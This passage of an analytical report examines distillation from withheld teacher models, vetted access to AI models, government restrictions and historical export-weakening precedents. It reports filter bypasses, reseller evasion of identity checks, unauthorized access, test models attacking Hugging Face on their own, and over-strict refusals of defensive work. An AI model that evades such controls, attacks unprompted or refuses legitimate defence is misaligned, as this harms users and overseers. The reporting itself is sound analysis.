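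The scaling laws also suggest that a company would rarely train a frontier model just to produce one smaller product. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the computing power used to train the teacher, distilling a single student always gave a worse result than spending the total on training that student directly. Distillation did better only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, such as teaching several students or serving customers. Even then, ordinary training caught up once the student had enough data or computing power. To justify training a teacher, a company would need a family of products to distill from it or internal uses for it.

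### Llama 4 Behemoth

The best-documented unreleased teacher is Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced it alongside two far smaller models with downloadable weights, Scout and Maverick. Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights, with 288 billion active for any one token, compared with 17 billion in Maverick. Meta used a distillation loss of the kind described above and changed the balance between its two terms during training. It computed most of the teacher's probabilities during Behemoth's own pretraining, which spread the computation needed to run so large a model.

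In the announcement's summary, Meta credits Behemoth with improving both released models, but in the technical account it names only Maverick as the student. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" but gave no figures for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, so outsiders can't tell how much Behemoth contributed.

In April 2025, Meta said it hadn't released Behemoth because the model was still training. It didn't present Behemoth as a model it was keeping from rivals. By May it had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). In July, Analytics India Magazine cited a New York Times report that training was complete, that poor internal results had held up the release, and that teams had stopped testing the model. A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company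 had never released everything it developed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

Meta therefore kept Behemoth as an internal teacher mainly because it disappointed as a product. Critics also widely panned the Llama 4 models it taught, as Fortune (2026) recalled when Meta launched their successor, Muse Spark. Behemoth had about 17 times as many active weights as Maverick, so it may have run into the capacity gap, but Busbridge and colleagues tested nothing near that size, and Meta published no comparison with a smaller teacher.

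### Gemini Flash

Google has distilled its small models for several generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that models of Flash size and smaller learn from a teacher's next-token probabilities, and that Google saves space by storing only a limited number of them per position. Its description of the method doesn't identify the teacher.

In Latent Space's February 2026 interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, the interviewer asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, whether the company was holding back a larger Ultra model and distilling from it. Dean answered that some of Google's models are internal and not necessarily meant for release, and that it can also distill from its Pro models. This is good evidence that Google has unreleased models and suggests that it distills from some of them, but Dean did not confirm that Google had distilled a particular Flash model from a particular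 unreleased one.

Google's product documents do not make clear whether its smaller released models were distilled from larger ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation", and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) instead names the earlier Gemini 3 Flash as the foundation. "Based on" could mean distillation, shared weights or a shared training method. Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model named in the first two documents, was already public.

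In the summer of 2026, Google looked more like a company keeping its teacher to itself. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that Google released new Flash models in July while Gemini 3.5 Pro remained in testing. By early September Google had released four Flash models in 106 days but not 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June. The reported reason was again disappointing performance. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account that Google discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on Flash. Flash models also take less computing power to modify, and Google was short of it. The absence of 3.5 Pro is weak evidence of a hidden teacher, because Google may simply have failed to build a flagship model worth selling.

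### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis described a case much closer to deliberate withholding. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well, but that Anthropic had chosen not to release it. They wrote that Anthropic instead used the model to generate training data and judge answers for an upgraded version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their account, selling Opus made little economic sense because the upgraded Sonnet was much better at nearly the same running cost. They did not mention keeping the model from rivals.

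Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted his denial as ruling out training data written by Opus.

The wording is broad enough for that, but it doesn't make clear which Sonnet Amodei meant. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name in October, and SemiAnalysis made its claim about the upgrade. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months before the essay, or roughly January to April 2024, which fits only the original. But he seems to mean the upgrade when he praises Sonnet's programming, as noted in *Anthropic CEO*, a commentary on the Hugging Face website.

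Both accounts could be true if the denial covers only the original model, but if it covers both versions, SemiAnalysis was wrong. Amodei was in a position to know, whereas Patel and colleagues named no source for their central claim, so the case is too uncertain to prove that Anthropic kept a model back as a teacher.

One could similarly suspect that Claude Opus 4.7 was taught by Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) gives safety concerns as the reason for holding Mythos back. The existence of a stronger internal model alone doesn't show that Opus 4.7 learned from it.

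### Copying at second hand

A rival that distills the released student copies the teacher only indirectly. How much this protects the teacher's capabilities depends on what the student failed to learn from the teacher and how much more the rival loses in copying the student.

Suppose the company's student keeps 90% of the teacher's ability on some task, and a rival keeps 80% of the ability of any model it copies. The rival would reach 80% of the teacher's level by copying the teacher, but only 72% by copying the student, so keeping the teacher internal lowers the rival's result by eight percentage points. If the company improves its distillation until the student keeps 98%, the rival reaches 78.4%, and the reduction shrinks to 1.6 points.

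Real losses may not multiply so neatly, but whatever the exact figures, the company faces a conflict. It wants the student to be as close to the teacher as possible because customers pay for that ability, but the closer the student gets, the less protection the company gains by withholding the teacher. Dean described distilled models as getting very close to Google's largest. They can also match other companies' larger models on particular tasks. In a programming test that Shao reported, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs, but Gemini cost an average of $2.36 per task and Claude $11.84.

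Dean also said that for several generations the new Flash had equaled or beaten the previous Pro. If that pattern held, a company that sold only Flash-sized student models would still expose each Pro's general level of ability about one generation late, except for any skills the smaller models never learn.

Some research on long chains of distillation suggests that the first copy loses the most. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait, rather than a skill, through ten generations of students. The trait dropped a lot at first, then faded slowly. A probe of the models' internal activity measured it at about 57% of the teacher's level in the tenth generation, and the fitted curve predicted 51% in the thirtieth. If capabilities behaved the same way, most of the loss would occur when the company distilled its own model, and the rival's copying would add little to it.

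That condition is very doubtful. The trait passed from model to model through data with no obvious connection to it, and every model in a chain started from the same weights. A rival normally starts from a different model, and earlier research suggests that hidden traits don't pass between different models. Ordinary skills do still pass between them, because those skills are visible in the text.

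The theoretical paper *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) considers chains of distilled models in which each is smaller than the last. The characteristics it tracks disappear over the generations if the models shrink faster than a critical rate, but can persist if they shrink more slowly. However, a rival can train a student larger than the model it copies, so the models need not shrink at that step.

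There are some signs that copying a model that was itself distilled causes problems. Developers call this "breathing second-hand smoke", and *TraceForge* (2026) repeats their warning that the resulting model may get stuck in loops while reasoning, which rarely happens after training directly on Claude or GPT. The warning is based more on practitioners' experience than on measurement. Further reinforcement learning might also remove the fault, as it repaired much of the damage from the defenses that Javaheri and colleagues tested.

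Because of the capacity gap, the released student could be a better pretraining teacher for a rival's small model than the withheld larger model would have been. This applies most when the company publishes the student's weights, because the rival can then run the student and read all its probabilities. Meta kept Behemoth internal but published Maverick's weights, which gave anyone who downloaded them the same advantages in distilling from Maverick that Meta had.

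To measure how much a rival loses when it can train only on text from a released student and not from the frontier teacher, researchers would have to train two identical models, one on each kind of text, then give both the same reinforcement learning. Published work seems to contain no such comparison, though a company that already distills its own models could run one cheaply.

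## Restricting the strongest models to vetted customers and governments

A company that doesn't put its best model on general sale can still sell it to customers it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted models or features in this way, sometimes at the US government's request. They have usually said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse, above all hacking, and only occasionally to prevent copying of their models.

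### How a company checks its customers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on 6 October 2026, has the most detailed public rules. Claude's filters normally block many requests that could help a hacker. The program loosens these filters for security professionals, who often have to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

An applicant needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, student cards and employee badges don't count, and an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant then describes the security work and asks for one of three levels of access.

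| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming and sorting software flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
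| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

To protect their access, customers at every level must replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. The two higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organization controls.

Approval covers work on the customer's own code and systems and the customer's independent bug bounty research (looking for flaws in other organizations' software for a reward). A security firm that wants to use the program for clients needs separate approval, and those clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic can remove a firm that breaks this rule. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers, normally for 30 days with its strongest models, and says it uses them only for safety and never to train Claude.

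Anthropic wrote these rules with hackers in mind, but they would also hinder distillation. Alibaba's alleged campaign needed about 26 exchanges per account per day. With 75 users, the same campaign would need more than 8,500 per user per day. The cap limits the number of users, not requests, so it wouldn't block that traffic, but the traffic would be easy to notice. Defense Access has no such cap for organizations.

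### Early checks on identity and ownership

OpenAI introduced organization verification for its API in April 2025. Developers had to show a government-issued ID to use some of its most advanced models, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the requirement because a small minority of developers broke its usage policies. It did not give copying of its models as a reason, though the 90-day rule makes it slower to open thousands of accounts.

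Anthropic was more explicit that September, when it barred companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control. The rule applies to any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, including a growing number in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. Anthropic argued that such companies could be forced to share data with their governments, could help build military tools, and could use distillation to speed up their own AI development. It expected to lose some business because of the ban.

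An ownership test is harder to apply than to state. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese group fails it, but one with a 45 percent Chinese stake passes, however much influence the Chinese investor has. Anthropic also has to find out who the owners are, and a registration number alone may not show that.

### Mythos, Project Glasswing and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program that gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access because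 it wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic did not present the restriction as a defense against copying. If that had been its purpose, including Google among the partners would have been odd, because Google sells a competing model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Restricted access was meant to give defenders a temporary head start.

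A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but with different filters. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a filter, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

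Anthropic did name copying as a reason for a filter on the public model, which also sends requests that look like part of a distillation campaign to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes another filter, which covers help with building frontier AI, such as designing chips or the systems that train large models. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop a competing model, but a filter also works on people who ignore the terms. However, Anthropic tells users when the weaker model has taken over, so a distiller can learn which requests to disguise.

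Restricting Mythos 5 did little to keep its general abilities from rivals. A follower lab that wanted to copy the model's skill at programming or office work could query Fable 5 instead, if it got past the distillation filter. The identity checks restricted access only to the hacking and biology skills.

Mythos Preview was different because the public had no Anthropic model of its class for 63 days. Under the formula for a follower's lag, a hold of that length adds about two months to the lag if the follower depends fully on the newest public model, and about one month if it depends on that model by half. The added lag was a side effect of the hold, which was a security measure and ended when Anthropic judged its filters good enough for a public release.

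### The government's part in June and July 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell customers' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its current identity checks would not fully solve that problem, because they accept a driver's license, which usually doesn't prove citizenship.

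The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed a set of American organizations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

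Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners, citing security. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI started with 20 partners on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

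OpenAI could not explain how officials decided. Its executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company called its cooperation voluntary but said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. The limits had ended by 8 July, but a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

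An executive order from early June told agencies to set up a scheme in which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models, Fortune (2026) reported. While this legal framework was pending, officials made decisions case by case, without published criteria. The reported reason in both cases was security, and copying was not a stated reason in either.

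### The objection that limits help China

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected publicly while both restrictions were in force. He wrote that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favoring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported similar complaints. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that AI had progressed because the leading companies constantly tried to overtake each other. Investors feared that AI companies would be worth less if the government could delay their most valuable products.

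The two restrictions were too short to show much either way. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was limited for about 12, while Chinese models lag by seven months on average. Delays that short neither hold a follower back much nor eliminate America's lead. Sacks and the investors have a better case about the future. A company that can't predict whether it will be allowed to sell a model, or to whom, will find it harder to justify the cost of building one, and Chinese developers face no American limits.

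Axios also cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. If the evaluations are right, an order against foreign customers denies them little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and some will buy from Chinese suppliers instead. Use of open Chinese models surged in those weeks, but Axios linked the rise to customers' efforts to cut costs, so it is poor evidence that the restrictions drove customers away.

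Some in the industry supported the government's involvement. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, called it "super important" but wanted a better balance between safety and access. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Most of the complaints Axios gathered were about the lack of rules. A published standard would address those complaints without removing the restrictions, but it would not satisfy Sacks, who objects to the restrictions themselves.

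### GPT-6 Astra and the later Mythos models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. It declined to name the other testers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

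OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI said it strengthened its protections because people might misuse the model and because the model might take harmful actions on its own. It did not mention copying. A rival that distills the public version will collect fewer examples of hacking, but OpenAI's distillation experiment suggests that it may still learn some hacking skill from permitted defensive work.

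Forlini also gave an example of the harm over-strict filters can do. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. This supports Sacks's worry about pushing customers toward China, although the problem came from filters on models already for sale. Vetting could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack.

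Anthropic has continued to release models in pairs. On 1 September it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. These too are a single model, and Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on the same test of scientific research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again gives misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the reason for restricting access.

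Vetted access has also become much broader. In April, about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. Since November, independent security researchers with a passport and a paid Claude subscription have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2, with a decision due in about two days. This expansion suits a program meant to help as many defenders as possible, whereas a company trying to keep a model away from rivals would want few users.

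### Where vetting breaks

Within about two weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, Bloomberg reported that a group had been using the model without authorization continuously since its release. One member was an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the training-data company Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

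The group got in through a contractor to whom Anthropic had given access for other reasons, so nobody had to deceive the vetting process. Someone trying to copy the model through distillation could have used the same access to collect its answers until Anthropic noticed.

Resellers are a bigger problem for models on general sale. A report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Chinese users and companies kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad even after the developers tightened their checks. The resellers use free relay software that sends a customer's request through another account, so the developer sees only that account. People had copied and modified two of the software's public repositories about 11,000 times, and operators used such tools to serve customers including Alibaba, Baidu and Tsinghua University, according to ASIS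 International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the top listings for Claude access showed 50,000 transactions.

An identity check confirms who opened an account but not who uses it. A reseller can pay someone with a valid passport to pass the check, then share the account with hundreds of others. Keys that expire within a week and limits on devices make this harder. Ordinary accounts have fewer such restrictions, which helps explain how Alibaba could allegedly run its campaign in the spring of 2026, more than seven months after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies. The ban gave Anthropic a clear reason to close the accounts it found but did not help it find them.

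Approved customers are another possible source of leaks. An employee could pass on answers, or the customer could train its own model on them. Anthropic's records would help it investigate, but some organizations are exempt from data storage and keep that exemption inside the program, so there may be nothing to search. Customers who reach a model through another company's cloud can also be harder to monitor. Anthropic's staff can't yet review automated safety warnings on Amazon's Bedrock service, so Anthropic has mostly kept the program off it, but OpenAI used Bedrock as one of the routes to GPT-5.6 during the limited preview.

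Vetting works best when the group of customers is small and the company watches it closely. The company can then notice unusual volumes of use, and an identified customer under contract has something to lose. Each expansion adds accounts, contractors and employees to watch. No reported leak shows that a rival has distilled a restricted Mythos model, but a careful rival would try to leave no evidence.

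### Who gets the advantage

Selective access also raises a question of fairness, because the developer decides which businesses can use its best model, and their competitors have to do without. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named Glasswing partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not on the list. The exclusion went further outside the United States and its allies. The New York Times, as quoted by ASIS International, pointed out that many Chinese banks and energy companies run the same software in which Mythos Preview found flaws; those companies had no part in the program.

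Anthropic responds that it chose partners by how many people they protect. For most of those added in June, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Much of the benefit also reaches outsiders. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run, and the maintainers' fix protects every user who installs the update. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

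This is a good defense of the first choices, when the company had a dangerous model and only weeks to decide. It is a weaker defense of the advantages that partners keep to themselves. A bank that scans its private code gets a benefit that doesn't reach other banks' customers, and a security company that learns early how to work with the model can sell that experience.

OpenAI has disclosed less. It described the kind of organization that could use Astra's full hacking abilities but would not name the organizations it chose, so outsiders cannot check whether they fit the description. The limits on GPT-5.6 were even less transparent, because OpenAI itself did not know the government's criteria.

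The October rules improved vetting at Anthropic by specifying what each applicant must prove. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar evidence. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, though to the same company that turned them down.

Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. It sells Claude Security, which scans code, suggests repairs and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Other companies, though, cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model. That rule has a plausible safety reason, since a customer who can prompt the model directly could ask it for an attack, but the rule also protects Anthropic's sales. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this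 kind, but in October it was still running admissions itself, with the US government taking part only at the highest level.

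## What weakened export versions of weapons, encryption and chips show

Governments and companies have long sold outsiders weaker versions of their best technology to gain money or allies without strengthening an enemy. AI companies similarly want revenue without teaching their rivals. How well selling weaker versions worked depended largely on whether buyers could get something better elsewhere.

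### Soviet tanks and fighters

The Soviet Union often sold its clients weaker versions of the weapons its own forces used, known in the West as "monkey models". The MiG-23MS, a fighter for Arab customers such as Libya and Syria in the 1970s, had a radar from the older MiG-21 and lacked the Soviet version's longer-range missiles. The T-72M tank had weaker armor than the newest Soviet T-72s and often came with older ammunition. These versions still sold in large numbers because most buyers had no Western supplier willing to arm them.

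Moscow had good reason to expect its exported weapons to reach its enemies. After Egypt broke with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, it passed MiG-23s to China and to the United States, whose pilots flew them secretly in Nevada. The Americans learned less from export aircraft than they would have from front-line ones. But weakening exports did not protect against defectors. In 1976 a Soviet pilot flew a front-line MiG-25 to Japan, where American specialists helped take it apart.

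Nobody can say how many years exporters gained by selling weakened versions. The practice also hurt buyers in war. Iraq's T-72s did badly against American M1A1 tanks in 1991, although poor training, American air power and better American night sights probably mattered at least as much as the export specifications.

### The fighters nobody bought

Foreign buyers of American weapons had more choice. In 1977 President Carter restricted foreign sales of front-line fighters and stopped companies from developing weapons purely for export. Many friendly air forces flew the Northrop F-5, a simple, cheap fighter, and wanted a successor. In 1980 Carter made an exception for an "FX" fighter that would fall between the F-5E and the F-16, the US Air Force's new aircraft. Manufacturers had to pay to develop it themselves.

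General Dynamics offered the F-16/79, an F-16 with an older engine that produced about a quarter less thrust and needed heavy heat shielding. Northrop built the F-20 Tigershark, which had a new engine, a modern radar and missiles that could hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. Northrop claimed that the F-20 was competitive with the F-16 and much cheaper. The F-20 was therefore not much of a weakened aircraft, but the US Air Force did not fly it. Foreign air forces wanted the shared upgrades, spare parts and prestige that came with an aircraft the US Air Force flew.

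In 1981 the Reagan administration relaxed the policy and agreed to sell F-16s to Pakistan, Venezuela and South Korea. The market for FX fighters collapsed. Singapore chose the F-16/79, then switched to the ordinary F-16 once that was available. Northrop built three F-20s, sold none and gave up in 1986, after spending about $1.2 billion.

Taiwan wanted to buy the FX, a weaker fighter meant for export, but Washington refused in 1982 to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The refusal led Taiwan to develop its own fighter, the Ching-kuo, with help from American companies. It first flew in 1989. When the United States agreed in 1992 to sell Taiwan 150 of the more capable F-16s, Taiwan cut its planned purchase of Ching-kuos from about 250 to 130.

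### The F-22 export ban

In 1997 Congress banned the export of any version of the F-22 stealth fighter, fearing that the technology would leak, and it kept the ban even though Japan, Israel and Australia showed interest. Without foreign orders, the United States bore the whole cost and stopped at 187 operational aircraft. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production for another 194 would cost about $50 billion.

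The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. The US ban on exporting the F-22 probably explains only a small part of that gap, since China also had to learn to manufacture such an aircraft. The ban also did not stop theft. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to helping hackers steal American contractors' data, in a case that involved the F-22, the F-35 and a transport plane.

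Japan ordered the F-35 instead and began planning a stealth fighter of its own. In 2022 it merged that project into a joint program with Britain and Italy. The program aims to put this substitute into service in 2035, which would be 38 years after the ban.

### Forty-bit encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys had no more than 40 secret bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in a 128-bit American edition and a 40-bit international one.

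In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message from the international edition, which used a 40-bit key, in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. At Goldberg's speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10²³ years.

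Foreign customers soon had alternatives, because the mathematics of strong encryption was public. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library that later became the basis of OpenSSL. Another Australian program, Fortify, restored 128-bit encryption to Netscape's export browser. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000. The limits had probably kept many ordinary users abroad on weak encryption for several years, which helped American intelligence, but foreign governments and companies that wanted strong encryption could get it.

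Web servers still supported the weak encryption 15 years after the policy ended. They had to communicate with both editions of the browser, so the protocol included an "export" mode, and many operators never turned it off. In the FREAK attack, which researchers disclosed in March 2015, an attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a weak 512-bit key, which faulty browsers accepted even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with around $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the secure servers that browsers trusted still offered the export mode, including the server for the National Security Agency (NSA) website.

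Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Many servers used the same prime number, so after a week of computation on that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. This exposed 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites. The US government had intended the weakness for foreigners, but it now endangered Americans as well.

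### Nvidia's chips for China

Chips are the closest precedent, since the customers include Alibaba and DeepSeek, which American AI companies accuse of distilling their models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed just within the limits, but the government later restricted each of those in turn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

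| Chip | Full version | What Nvidia changed | Time before new US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | About a year |
| H800 | H100 | Link slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | About seven months |
| H20 | H100 | Computing power cut by about 85%, with faster memory | About 17 months |

The link matters because developers train a large model on many chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow link leaves the chips waiting. But the H800 had essentially all of the H100's computing power for AI, and DeepSeek found ways to work around the slower link.

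DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved part of each chip for communication, scheduled transfers to run during calculation, and limited how many machines processed each token. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. It reported results comparable to GPT-4o's, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

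By then, the US government had changed its test. In October 2023 it replaced the limit on link speed with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance relative to chip area. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20 and two smaller chips. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

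The H20 was poor at the calculations that dominate pretraining, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. This also made it useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers. The export rules limited computing power just as the industry was finding more uses for chips with little of it.

In April 2025 the US government required a license to export the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. In August the US government allowed sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds, but Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip. Some Chinese chips already had more raw computing power than the H20. Chinese internet companies still preferred Nvidia, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, because no domestic product matched CUDA, the software developers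 use to program Nvidia's chips.

### The H200 and the rules in late 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the decision partly to fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, but argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping the controls. Unlike the H20, the H200 is not a weakened chip. China was getting the full version late, since Nvidia had announced it two years earlier and had since moved on to a newer generation, Blackwell.

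Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each application separately for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

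Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company's interim chief executive gave no reason.

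Chinese companies themselves wanted the chips. The unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies also ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker workstation chip that needs no special approval, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia warned that it might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Air forces had turned down the F-16/79 because they could get an F-16, but Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so they compete for the weaker ones. Their own government holds them back. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's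 exit* (2026).

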